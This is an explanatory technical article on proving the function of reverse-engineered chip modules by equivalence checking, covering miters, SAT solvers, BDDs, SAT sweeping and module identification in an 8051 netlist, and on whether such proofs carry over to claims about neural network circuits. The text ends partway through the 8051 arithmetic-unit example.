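# Proving what a recovered hardware module computes, and whether neural networks allow the same proof

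## Recovered modules, neural networks and the meaning of "the same function"

Verifying a reverse-engineered circuit means proving that a group of logic gates that an analyst has extracted from a finished chip's design computes a stated function on every possible input. Engineers can often prove this for functions such as addition. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks make similar claims, such as that part of a network adds two numbers or finds the larger of them, but they mostly support those claims with experiments on a sample of inputs. Whether the engineers' kind of proof could also work for neural networks depends on how the proof works, how networks differ from gates, and what "the same function" means.

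### From a chip to a list of gates

People take chips apart to look for hidden malicious circuits, catch counterfeits or find out whether a competitor has copied a design. For an ordinary chip, the laboratory first dissolves the plastic package with acid. It then strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, stitches the pictures together and uses image recognition to find the transistors and wires. The result is a netlist, which lists the logic gates (such as AND, OR and NOT), the one-bit memory cells called flip-flops, and the wires between them.

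A netlist lacks most of what a designer would use to explain the chip. Designers write in a hardware language in which one line can add two 64-bit numbers and every register and module has a name. A synthesis program translates that text into gates. The translation loses names, hierarchy, word-level structure and the parameters of any generator that produced the design, according to *HWRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on reverse engineering. One of its examples is a small design with 2,072 cells and 188 flip-flops, whose wires are labelled only n1 to n2073.

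Words disappear because gates work on single bits. A 64-bit register becomes 64 separate flip-flops, and *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation* (2024) notes that nothing in the netlist links them any more. Module boundaries disappear because the synthesis program optimizes for a small, fast circuit and will merge logic from two neighbouring modules if that saves gates. The circuit still computes the same function, but the structure that explained it is gone.

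Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers from two decades of hardware reverse engineering, divide the way back into four steps:

- Partitioning sorts the "sea of gates" into groups that might be modules or words. Useful clues include dense wiring inside a group and control signals that several flip-flops share.
- Module identification assigns a function to each group, for example "this is an adder".
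- Algorithmic recovery combines the identified modules with the control logic that steers them, to get a description of the procedure that the chip carries out.
- Sensemaking asks what that procedure is for. So far only human experts have done this, by hand.

Proof comes in when an analyst identifies modules. The analyst can compare the wiring of a group of gates with a library of known designs, but Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that one logic function may have many gate-level implementations, so even a slight deviation makes a structural match fail. Comparing what the gates compute avoids this problem and lets a program confirm or refute a suspected match.

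Calling a module an "adder" involves several guesses, though. The analyst has to decide which gates belong to the module, which wires are its inputs and outputs, and in what order those wires form numbers. 128 input wires have about 10^215 possible orderings, far too many to try, so analysts use clues such as which bits of the sum each wire can affect. The lowest bit of a number can affect every bit of the sum through the carries, whereas the highest bit affects only the top. If the analyst draws the wrong boundary or swaps two wires, the proof will fail even if the chip does contain an adder.

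A wrong guess therefore wastes time but doesn't make the result incorrect, so an unreliable guesser can work with a reliable checker. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) relies heavily on this approach. Language models rewrite pieces of a netlist as readable hardware code, and a checker proves each rewrite correct before the system accepts it. A final proof compares the assembled result with the original netlist, so nobody has to trust the language models.

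A proof at this level applies only to the netlist, so it cannot show that the netlist matches the silicon. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all netlist-analysis methods assume an error-free netlist, an assumption they call unrealistic for netlists traced from photographs of a chip.

### What a proof of equivalence asserts

A Boolean function f: {0,1}^n → {0,1}^m maps n input bits to m output bits. A specification states exactly which function a module is supposed to compute. For a 64-bit adder, it could be that for all 64-bit numbers a and b, the output is a + b, with any carry out of the top bit dropped. Here n is 128 and m is 64. The specification can also be another circuit, such as a trusted textbook adder.

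Two circuits are equivalent if they return the same output on every input. Trying every input works for small circuits but takes too long for larger ones. The adder has 2^128 inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years.

Flip-flops complicate the definition because a circuit with memory can give different outputs for the same input at different times. The usual remedy is to cut the circuit at its flip-flops, treating each flip-flop's output as an extra input to the remaining logic and its input as an extra output. The remaining logic has no memory, and the definition applies unchanged to each of its pieces, which engineers call logic cones.

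Equivalence checking either proves that two such circuits agree on every input or finds an input on which they differ. Its basic tool is the miter, a circuit that feeds the same input to both designs and outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2022) give a very small example. One design inverts a and b and joins the results with an AND gate, while the other joins a and b with an OR gate and inverts the result. The miter compares their outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.

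| a | b | (NOT a) AND (NOT b) | NOT (a OR b) | Miter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros, so the designs are equivalent even though they use different gates. Suppose an engineer had mistakenly built the second design as NOT (a AND b). For a = 0, b = 1, the correct design outputs 0 and the mistaken one outputs 1, so the miter outputs 1 and this input is a counterexample. If the designs have several output bits, the miter has one XOR gate for each pair of corresponding outputs and an OR gate that combines the XOR results, so it outputs 1 if any pair differs.

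The table for a large circuit is too long to write out, so a program translates the miter into a Boolean formula, roughly as long as the two circuits together, and passes it to a SAT solver. The solver tries either to find an assignment that makes the formula true, which would be a counterexample to equivalence, or to prove that none exists, which would prove the circuits equivalent.

The two answers differ greatly in how easily a sceptic can check them. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by simulating both circuits once. *Estimating the hardness of SAT encodings for Logical Equivalence Checking* (Semenov, Chukharev and colleagues, 2022) reports that a modern solver, given the formula for two circuits without the miter's final comparison, usually finds a valid run of both within a fraction of a second. Adding the few clauses that require the outputs to differ can make the formula very hard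 to solve, because the solver then has to rule out a difference across all inputs at once.

### How hard the question is, and for whom

Deciding whether two Boolean circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly; NP is the corresponding class for "yes" answers. Circuit equivalence is in coNP because an input on which the circuits differ certifies the "no". It is coNP-complete because it is also at least as hard as every other problem in that class. A Boolean formula is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 0 exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, so a fast method for equivalence would also be a fast method for satisfiability, the first problem proved NP-complete.

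Two consequences follow, both under assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can check equivalence for all pairs of circuits in time polynomial in their size. Jordan (2013) points out in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* that although simple rewriting rules, such as the one behind the table above, can turn any formula into any equivalent one, some equivalent pairs need a chain of rewrites longer than any polynomial in their size unless NP = coNP.

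The completeness result concerns the hardest cases and how effort grows as circuits grow. It doesn't imply that a typical circuit, or any particular 64-bit adder, is hard. Malik and Zhang (2009) stress the words "worst case" because practical problems don't come from an adversary who wants the solver to fail, and solvers exploit that. Kondratiev, Gribanova and Semenov (2026) note in *Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Decomposing Hard CircuitSAT Instances* that solvers efficiently handle many formulas with tens or hundreds of thousands of variables and clauses.

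They also name exceptions, such as circuits that multiply integers or sort numbers. These give formulas that the best solvers can't solve in reasonable time even at fairly small sizes. Semenov and colleagues built test pairs with only 40 input bits that no leading solver could handle in a reasonable time when run on its own. Forty bits allow about a trillion inputs, far fewer than the adder's 10^38, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty.

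A better guide, according to Azriel and colleagues, is whether the two circuits share internal signals. Solvers look for pairs of signals, one in each design, that they can prove equal and then use to shorten the rest of the proof. Two multipliers built on different plans may have few such pairs. This is only a rule of thumb. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026), a study of the dominant type of SAT solver, concludes that no known measure both captures the structure of real-world formulas and guarantees short proofs. Engineers know that the method usually works and that it fails on some families of problems, but they can't in general tell beforehand whether it will work on a given problem.

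### Networks, and claims about their parts

A neural network is also a function, usually from a list of numbers to a list of numbers. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result. In a ReLU network the units replace a negative result with zero, so a unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A classifier outputs one score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

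A ReLU network with two units can compute the absolute value of x, since max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x| for every real number x. Only the first unit is on when x is positive, and only the second is on when x is negative. In each case the network's graph is a straight line. In larger ReLU networks too, each activation pattern (a record of which units are on and which are off) has its own region of inputs, and the whole network is linear within that region.

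Training sets the weights of a real network by adjusting them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples, and the resulting weights are seldom round numbers. A trained version of the two-unit network might compute 1.01 × max(0, x) + 0.98 × max(0, −x). Most people would say that this is more or less the absolute value, but a miter would report a difference at every input except zero.

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, face that question in much larger systems. When they claim that part of a network computes something, they typically mean they have found a network circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a describable computation on some kind of input. Like an analyst describing a recovered module, they identify a part and assign it a function. To support the claim, they commonly switch off or overwrite components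 and measure how the output changes on a sample of inputs.

The analogy between chips and neural networks is imperfect, because a chip analyst is trying to recover a design that somebody wrote and synthesis erased, whereas a trained network never had a written design for its parts. Those parts may compute no simple function, or compute one only approximately, and a description such as "this part detects a repeated name" may be too vague to serve as a specification.

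### Grades of agreement

If exact agreement is too strict a requirement, weaker ones can be used. In the table, f is the recovered module or the network, and g is the specification or a second network.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | f(x) = g(x) for every input x |
| Exact on a care set | f(x) = g(x) for every input that the module can actually receive from the rest of the system |
| Epsilon-equivalence | The outputs of f and g differ by at most ε for every input in a stated region |
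| Same top answer | f and g give their highest score to the same label for every input in a stated region |
| Low disagreement rate | For an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x) is at most δ |

Care sets arise naturally in hardware. If four wires only ever carry a decimal digit, six of their sixteen patterns never occur, so the module's behavior on those six doesn't matter. Epsilon-equivalence suits the imperfect absolute value. For inputs between −10 and 10, the error never exceeds 0.2, so the claim holds with ε = 0.2. Over the whole number line, it fails for every ε because the error grows with x, so the claim must state the region it covers.

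Two networks can produce similar scores but give different answers. Suppose one network scores two labels 0.51 and 0.49 and another scores them 0.49 and 0.51. The scores differ by only 0.02, yet the answers are opposite. Networks can also give the same answer with very different scores, such as 0.9 and 0.1 from one and 0.6 and 0.4 from the other. Epsilon-equivalence guarantees the same answer only where the highest score exceeds the next highest by more than 2ε.

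Relaxing the requirement in either of these ways does not make the worst case easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are epsilon-equivalent is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the same for deciding whether they give the same top answer. Both properties must still hold for every input in the region, so a single counterexample refutes either one.

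A disagreement rate is a different kind of claim because it allows rare counterexamples. If all inputs are equally likely, an adder that gives one wrong sum among its 2^128 inputs has a disagreement rate of 2^−128, which no feasible amount of random testing could distinguish from zero. Someone hiding a malicious circuit in a chip would want a trigger this rare. The rate also depends on the input distribution, and inputs that almost never occur in testing may be common in use or chosen by an attacker. For real-valued outputs, the rate of exact disagreement is not very informative. The two versions of the absolute value, for example, disagree with probability 1 on inputs drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. The rate becomes informative when the outputs are labels or the comparison allows a tolerance.

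This leaves three questions. Why do proofs about Boolean circuits succeed as often as they do, when the general problem is so hard? What blocks the same proofs for neural networks? A network running on a computer is also bits and gates, so in principle one could build a miter for it. Where exact proof is out of reach, is one of the weaker grades enough to show what people want to conclude, such as that there is no hidden trigger or that an explanation is true?

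## Two 64-bit adders proved equal

Suppose an analyst has cut a module out of a netlist and believes it adds two 64-bit numbers. The specification is a textbook adder that computes the carries one position at a time. The recovered module uses a faster scheme, so its gates look quite different. There are 2^128 possible inputs, too many to compare the two adders by testing every one.

Engineers have two main ways around this. They convert both circuits into a standard form in which equal functions look identical, or they search for an input on which the circuits differ and prove that none exists. Both methods succeed on adders because each bit position depends on the positions below it only through the carry.

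### Two ways to compute a carry

Number the bit positions from 0, the lowest, to 63. Position i receives one bit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a carry cᵢ from the position below. It produces a sum bit and a carry for the next position:

- sᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR cᵢ
- cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR (cᵢ AND (aᵢ OR bᵢ))

The outgoing carry is 1 when at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. The carry into position 0 is 0, unless the adder has an extra input for it. A circuit that computes the sum bit and the outgoing carry is a full adder, and a 64-bit ripple-carry adder is a chain of 64 of them. It needs few gates but is slow, because a carry that starts at the bottom may have to pass through every stage before the top bit is correct.

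A carry-lookahead adder reduces the delay by computing two signals for each position that don't depend on the incoming carry. The signal gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ is 1 when the position generates a carry regardless of the incoming carry. The signal pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ is 1 when the position passes an incoming carry on. In the sum 7 + 1, or 0111 + 0001 in binary, position 0 generates a carry and positions 1 and 2 propagate it. The circuit computes these signals for all positions in parallel, then combines them to compute the carry into position 3, which is 1.

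The lookahead adder in this example has 16 blocks of four positions. Within a block, it computes each carry directly from the g and p signals and the carry that enters the block. In the block that covers positions 4 to 7, the first two carries are:

- c₅ = g₄ OR (p₄ AND c₄)
- c₆ = g₅ OR (p₅ AND g₄) OR (p₅ AND p₄ AND c₄)

The formulas for c₇ and c₈ continue the pattern, and c₈ enters the next block. A carry now passes through at most 16 blocks instead of 64 stages. *PolyAdd* (Drechsler, 2020) describes an even faster version that combines blocks in a tree, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits.

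The two adders use different gates even where their formulas are similar. The ripple-carry adder uses aᵢ OR bᵢ where the lookahead adder uses aᵢ XOR bᵢ. Their outputs differ when both bits are 1, but that position then generates a carry anyway, so the result is the same. Comparing the wiring would reveal this mismatch, but a proof has to show that it is harmless.

### Comparing the functions as diagrams

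A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a series of tests. Each node tests one variable and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at the function's value, and all paths must test the variables in the same order.

Take the carry out of a single position, with the order c, a, b. A full decision tree has seven tests and eight answers, one for each row of the truth table. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives three rules for shrinking such a tree without changing its function: merge equal answers, merge nodes that test the same variable and have the same exits, and remove any test whose two exits lead to the same place. In the carry tree, two of the four tests of b are pointless, because c and a have already settled the answer. The other two are duplicates. That leaves four tests:

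| Node | Tests | Exit for 0 | Exit for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | a | answer 0 | node 4 |
| 3 | a | node 4 | answer 1 |
| 4 | b | answer 0 | answer 1 |

For a fixed variable order, a function has only one fully reduced diagram. Each node represents what remains of the function after the earlier variables have received their values, and reduction leaves exactly one node for each different remainder that still depends on the variable tested there. These remainders depend on the function and the order but not on the gates, so the ripple-carry adder and the lookahead adder have the same diagram if they compute the same function. If they don't, the diagrams differ, and a path on which they give different answers is a counterexample.

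A program can build the circuit's diagram without starting from the full tree, which is as large as the truth table. It gives each input a diagram with one test, then goes through the circuit gate by gate, combining the diagrams of a gate's inputs into a diagram of its output. Each combination takes time at most proportional to the product of the sizes of the diagrams being combined, so the whole construction is fast as long as the diagrams stay small.

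Their size depends heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose the order interleaves the two numbers, starting from the lowest position: a₀, b₀, a₁, b₁ and so on. After the tests for one position, the rest of the sum depends on the earlier bits only through whether there was a carry, so the diagram has just two ways to continue. Each further position adds three tests, arranged like nodes 2 to 4 above. In lecture slides with the same title as his survey, Bryant gives 31 nodes for all the outputs of a 4-bit adder and 571 for those of a 64-bit adder, or nine more nodes for each extra bit.

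If the order instead lists all of a before any of b, the diagram needs about 1.8 × 10^19 nodes, compared with fewer than 200 for the interleaved order. The sum overflows exactly when b is at least 2^64 − a, so each value of a leaves a different condition on b. After testing all 64 bits of a, the diagram must therefore distinguish all 2^64 possible values.

A bad order makes the proof infeasible but can't make it wrong. Finding the best order is intractable, so programs rely on rules of thumb, such as following the wires back from the outputs and listing the inputs as they appear. Many also rearrange the variables during the construction, moving each one through the order and keeping it in the best position. An analyst who has worked out which wires form the two numbers already knows enough to choose a good order.

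Small diagrams for the final outputs don't guarantee a quick proof, because the program also has to build a diagram for every signal inside the circuit, and some of these could be much larger. Drechsler showed that the diagrams stay small for adders. With an incoming carry and the interleaved order, the diagram for sum bit i has at most 3i + 7 nodes, or 196 for the top bit of a 64-bit adder. The diagram for the carry out of position i has at most 3i + 6. In a lookahead adder, the signals that describe whether a whole block generates or propagates a carry need at most three tests for each position in the block. The circuit has a polynomial number of gates and each step takes polynomial time, so the entire proof does too.

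Drechsler proved the same for the ripple-carry adder and for the conditional-sum adder, which computes the upper half of the sum twice, once for each possible carry from the lower half, and selects the correct one. These results guarantee in advance that the proof will finish in polynomial time, although he doesn't calculate the exact running times. Such guarantees are unusual, even though formal tools often handle circuits with several million gates.

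### Searching for a difference

BDDs were the main tool for equivalence checking until about 2000. Engineers moved to SAT solvers because BDDs used too much memory on large arithmetic circuits, according to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A SAT solver looks for one input that makes the miter output 1, without building a complete representation of the function.

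Most solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by OR, and they have to satisfy every clause at once. Writing the miter's output directly in terms of its 128 inputs could produce an enormous formula. The Tseitin encoding avoids this by giving every wire its own variable and describing each gate separately. For a gate x = a AND b, three clauses are enough:

| Clause | Combination that it rules out |
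|---|---|
| (NOT x) OR a | x = 1 while a = 0 |
| (NOT x) OR b | x = 1 while b = 0 |
| x OR (NOT a) OR (NOT b) | x = 0 while a = b = 1 |

Only the four correct rows of the gate's truth table satisfy all three clauses. An OR gate also takes three clauses and an XOR gate takes four, so a full adder with two XOR gates, two AND gates and two OR gates takes 20. The ripple-carry adder has 64 full adders, so it takes 64 × 20 = 1,280 clauses. After encoding both adders and the comparison between them, the program adds a final clause requiring the miter's output to be 1.

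The solver then repeatedly guesses a value for some wire and follows the consequences through the clauses until it either satisfies every clause or reaches a contradiction. The lowest carry gives a complete example. With no incoming carry, both adders compute it as a₀ AND b₀. If x is the result in the ripple-carry adder and y is the result in the lookahead adder, two added clauses require them to differ: x OR y, and (NOT x) OR (NOT y).

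Suppose the solver guesses x = 1. The clauses for x then force a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 1, and the clauses for y force y = 1. This contradicts the requirement that x and y differ. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guess x = 1 and records a new clause, NOT x. With x = 0, the requirement that they differ forces y = 1, which forces a₀ = b₀ = 1, which forces x = 1. This second contradiction doesn't depend on any guess, so no solution exists, and the solver has ruled out all four inputs with a single guess.

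Recording the cause of a contradiction is called conflict learning, and it matters much more in a large formula. A solver may have made 50 guesses when it reaches a contradiction that only three of them caused. The learned clause forbids that combination of three for the rest of the search, whatever values the other 47 wires have. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) also describes how a solver that is backing up can skip the alternatives for any guess that played no part in the contradiction.

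If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no assignment of values to the wires is consistent with all the gates and sets the miter's output to 1. Any input on which the adders differed would give such an assignment, because the input determines the value of every wire. The result therefore proves that the adders agree on all 2^128 inputs.

It does so only if the solver has no bugs, which is why modern solvers can also write out their reasoning for a separate program to check. In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) tested this with Kissat, a leading solver, on 341 miters that each compared a circuit with an optimized version of itself. Kissat solved 335 of them while recording proofs, and the separate checker confirmed 331. The checker starts from the clauses, so it could miss an error in translating the gates into clauses.

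Biere and colleagues report that conflict learning alone fails in practice even on miters that compare a circuit with an exact copy of itself. A list of clauses doesn't show which wires in the two copies correspond, so the solver may have to rediscover the correspondence piece by piece. Kissat has two techniques for finding equal signals. It solved all 324 of these self-comparison problems with both techniques on, and 296 with both off and its other simplifications still on.

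### Matching the carries one by one

SAT sweeping looks for those correspondences deliberately and uses each one, called an internal match, to shorten the next proof. A typical program works as follows:

1. Merge any gates that have the same type and the same inputs.
2. Simulate both circuits on random inputs and group the signals that have agreed every time.
3. Take the candidate pair closest to the inputs, and give the SAT solver a small miter for that pair alone.
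4. If the solver proves the pair equal, replace one signal with the other throughout the circuit. If it finds an input on which they differ, add that input to the simulation, which splits this group and perhaps others.
5. Continue towards the outputs, then check the miter's final output.

Random simulation quickly eliminates most pairs of signals that aren't equal, but it can't prove that the remaining pairs are equal. In the adders, the carry into each position of the ripple-carry design will remain paired with the carry into the same position of the lookahead design.

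The first block starts from the shared inputs. Once the program has proved the block's four carries equal and merged them, both adders use the same wire for c₄. To prove that they agree on c₅, the solver can treat c₄ as a free input and ignore the logic that produced it. It needs to consider only a₄, b₄ and c₄, which have eight possible combinations. Proving c₆ equal involves five bits and 32 combinations, c₇ involves seven bits and 128, and c₈ involves nine bits and 512. That makes 680 combinations for a block and at most 10,880 for all 16 blocks, so even a program that tried every one would finish almost at once.

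The program can then match the sums without further search. Both designs compute sᵢ as aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR cᵢ, and cᵢ is now the same wire in both, so the program merges the XOR gates as duplicates. Every comparison in the miter now has the same signal on both sides, so the miter's output reduces to 0.

The program starts near the inputs, so each proof only has to go back to the last matched carry. If it started with the top sum bit, the first proof would involve all 128 inputs. The same approach can be used for a lookahead adder with a tree of blocks, but some of its carries depend on much longer blocks, so each proof may have to span more positions.

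A solver that treats an internal signal as a free input may find a "difference" that depends on a combination of values that can never occur. For example, g OR p and g XOR p differ only when g and p are both 1, which is impossible because g requires two equal bits and p requires two different ones. A solver that treated g and p as free inputs would report a difference anyway. Kuehlmann and colleagues, who used small BDDs instead of a SAT solver to match signals, replace the free inputs, one at a time, with the logic that drives them. This removes the false difference but makes the problem larger.

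Random simulation can also miss rare signal values. In a lookahead adder with a tree, one signal is 1 only when all 32 positions in a group propagate a carry, which happens on about one input in four billion. With random inputs, the signal will almost certainly look like a constant 0, and the solver has to find the exception. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, published in 2006 by Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, proposed making more use of each such exception by flipping one input bit at a time and simulating the results. This often separates other signals that only looked equal. On four circuits, it cut the number of solver calls that ended in a counterexample by 45% and the time those calls took by 35%.

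### How much sweeping helps

The benefit varies greatly from circuit to circuit. The table gives how many problems each method solved within its time limit, which was 30 minutes for Mishchenko and colleagues, 5,000 seconds for Biere and colleagues, and an hour for Chen and colleagues.

| Problems | SAT solver without sweeping | With sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| 18 public circuits and resynthesized versions (Mishchenko and colleagues) | 4 | 18 |
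| 16 industrial problems (Mishchenko and colleagues) | 6 | 16 |
| 341 circuits from 2012 and optimized versions (Biere and colleagues) | 329 | 336 |
| 324 circuits from 2020 and optimized versions (Biere and colleagues) | 305 | 309 |
| 50 industrial arithmetic problems (Chen and colleagues) | 26 | 25 with a standard tool, 45 with a hybrid |

The results for the 18 public circuits are the most dramatic, but they somewhat overstate the benefit of sweeping. Mishchenko and colleagues adjusted the size of each problem so that their own program would take about a minute, which put competing methods at a disadvantage. The program also simplifies the logic between rounds of sweeping, and without that step it took about twice as long on these circuits and nearly ten times as long on the industrial ones. On five of the 16 industrial problems, the plain solver was at least five times as fast as the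 program. Still, simplifying and merging did shrink the miters, on average to about half their original size after one round and about an eighth after two.

Biere and colleagues found smaller gains because their baseline was much stronger. Kissat already solved 96% of the 2012 problems without sweeping. With sweeping, it solved seven more and found 446,784 pairs of equal signals from the clauses, without access to the original circuit. More than 90% of the solver's queries during sweeping ended in a counterexample, so most of the effort goes into rejecting pairs that only look equal.

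Chen and colleagues found that the standard sweeping tool did no better than a plain SAT solver on circuits that combine adders with multipliers. The tool identified plausible internal matches but stalled on proving a few that contained long chains of XOR gates. Changing any one input of an XOR gate changes its output, so the solver cannot determine the output until every input is assigned, and a proof about a long chain can require exponentially many clauses.

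Their hybrid program switches methods for these pairs. If a pair has many XOR chains relative to its number of inputs, the program simulates every possible input, processing many at a time. For one pair with 26 inputs, the SAT solver took 904 seconds and exhaustive simulation took 0.65 seconds. For another with 64 inputs, the SAT solver took less than a hundredth of a second, while exhaustive simulation was far from finished after an hour. The hybrid was at least 100 times faster than the standard tool on 30% of the problems.

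Working with whole numbers instead of individual bits can also speed up sweeping. *SMT-Sweep* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) matches expressions such as a + b directly and reports an average speed-up of about 44 times over bit-level sweeping, though on only 11 problems. On two implementations of the AES encryption standard, the program took 7.55 seconds, against 58 for the bit-level tool. The method needs a description that still groups bits into numbers, so an analyst who starts from a netlist would first have to recover those groups.

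### Why the worst case rarely appears

Several features of digital circuits make these proofs possible. Each wire has only two possible values, so when a solver rules out one, the wire must have the other. Each gate has few inputs, so a couple of known values often determine a third. In the Tseitin encoding of an AND gate, each clause involves at most three wires.

Circuits also tend to pass little information between their parts. Berman and McMillan used this to bound the size of BDDs, as Bryant describes in his survey. Berman considered the simplest case, in which the blocks of a circuit lie in a line and all the wires run forwards. If the circuit has n inputs and at most w wires cross any point along the line, some variable order gives a BDD with at most n × 2^w nodes. For the top sum bit of an adder, w is 3 however long the numbers are, so with 128 inputs the diagram needs at most 1,024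 nodes. The true size is smaller, but the bound shows why the diagram grows in proportion to the length of the numbers instead of exponentially.

Two designs that engineers want to compare are also usually similar. Often one is an optimized version of the other and keeps many of the original's internal signals. Kuehlmann and colleagues add that 30% to 50% of the gates that design tools first generate for industrial circuits are redundant, so a program can merge many gates even within a single design.

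Reverse engineers can't rely on this to the same extent, because their specification isn't the source of the netlist. The ripple-carry and lookahead adders match internally only because both happen to compute the same carries. In its upper half, a conditional-sum adder computes two versions of most carries, one for each possible carry from the lower half, and then selects between the finished sums. The actual carry into position 33, for example, need not appear on any wire. Sweeping would then have to cover a longer stretch of logic without a match, whereas Drechsler's BDD proof would still work. An analyst whose proof stalls can also try a different textbook adder as the specification, since all correct adders compute the same function.

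An internal match has to be exact. The program can replace one carry with the other because the two are equal on every input, so even 64 replacements in a row can't affect anything further along. If two signals differed on just one of the 2^128 inputs, the program would have to keep them separate, even if the difference never reached an output. Mishchenko and colleagues listed miters with few or no internal matches as a problem for future work, and multipliers are the best-known source of such miters.

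## Naming the parts of an unlabelled processor

The proofs about adders began with a module whose 128 input wires were already sorted into two numbers. In the netlist of a whole processor, nothing marks where the adder is, which wires carry its operands, or whether there is an adder. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that finds such modules automatically. The analyst needs only the netlist and a datasheet that lists the chip's pins and main functions.

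The tool first uses the wiring pattern to propose a group of gates that might be, for example, a counter. It then uses logic to test whether the group behaves like one. One of the test designs is an open-source version of the 8051, an 8-bit microcontroller that Intel introduced in 1980. Its netlist has 8,093 gates and 2,748 one-bit memory cells, according to *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, a shorter paper by Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues from earlier the same year.

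### Finding repeated pieces

Circuits that process numbers usually repeat a small function, such as a full adder, for each bit position. Engineers call this function a bit slice.

To find bit slices, the tool looks at cuts. A cut of a wire is a set of earlier signals whose values together determine the value of that wire. Suppose four gates compute a carry:

- u = a AND b
- v = a OR b
- w = c AND v
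- x = u OR w

One cut of x is {u, w}, and on this cut x is an OR. Another is {a, b, c}, and on this cut x is the carry function of a full adder. The tool lists every cut with at most six inputs, an average of 15 to 35 per gate. It then compares the function on each cut with a library, ignoring the order of the inputs. The truth table of a six-input function has only 64 rows, so this comparison is exact and takes little compute.

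The next step joins matching slices into larger modules. If many slices share a signal that selects between two inputs, they probably form a multiplexer, which passes on one of two words. If each slice's output feeds the next slice, they may form an adder. In a 32-bit processor with floating-point arithmetic, the first pattern matched 140 multiplexers and 59 decoders, and the second matched 37 adders and subtractors.

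This approach misses modules with large slices or irregular connections. In the lookahead adder, the third carry of each block depends on seven bits, one more than the limit. The tool therefore also looks for words, which are groups of wires that carry the bits of one number. The inputs of a multiplexer it has already found probably form words, which it can trace through the surrounding logic.

To do so, it gives each bit of a known word the symbol D, which stands for either 0 or 1, and marks most other inputs as unknown. It then tries fixed values on up to three control wires at a time. If every wire in a target group comes out as D or its inverse, the word has passed through intact, and the target group is probably a word too. The technique comes from *WordRev*, a related 2013 paper.

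### Counters, decoders and register files

An up counter flips a bit exactly when all the lower bits are 1, so each flip-flop must feed itself and all the higher ones. The tool searches the netlist for sets of flip-flops connected this way. Other circuits can have the same wiring, so it also checks the logic.

The counter may have signals that enable it (e), reset it to 0 (r) or set its bits to 1 (s). The tool doesn't know which logic produces these signals, but it knows how each bit should depend on them:

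| Lower bits | Bit now | Bit after the next clock cycle |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 0 | (e AND NOT r) OR s |
| all 1 | 1 | (NOT e AND NOT r) OR s |
| not all 1 | 1 | (NOT r) OR s |
| not all 1 | 0 | s |

Because e, r and s are the same for the whole counter, each row should give the same function for every bit. The tool restricts the logic that drives each flip-flop to one row at a time and uses a SAT solver to check whether the results for different bits are equal. If they aren't, it rejects the candidate. The tool found five counters in the 8051.

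The published test compares only the first three rows, so a group of flip-flops that broke the rule only in the fourth row, where a 0 should normally stay 0, would pass. The label "counter" therefore means that the group has passed this test, which is slightly weaker than showing that it matches a complete specification.

The same is true of some other modules. A decoder turns a number into a signal on one of several wires. The tool uses BDDs to check that each output can be 1 and that no two outputs are ever 1 together, but this doesn't establish which number selects which output. For a register file, a small memory inside the processor, the tool checks that every address passes exactly one stored bit, or its inverse, to the output, that every stored bit has such an address, and that no two words can be written at once. It found a register file of 32 words of 32 bits each in the floating-point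 processor, but the analysis can't determine which bit of a word is the highest.

### Finding addition in the 8051's arithmetic unit

The 8051's arithmetic unit can add, subtract, rotate or negate 8-bit operands, with the operation set by control wires. The operations share gates, so a search for repeated adder slices fails. Instead, the tool finds three words and cuts out all the logic that leads from two of them to the third. Any other wires that enter this logic are side inputs, and some of them presumably select the operation.

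The analyst can't ask whether this module equals an adder, because for most control settings it doesn't. The useful question is whether some control setting makes it add correctly for all operands. With C for the module, a and b for the operands and y for the side inputs, the question is whether this formula is true:

∃y ∀a ∀b: C(a, b, y) = a + b

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". As before, the sum drops any carry out of the top bit.

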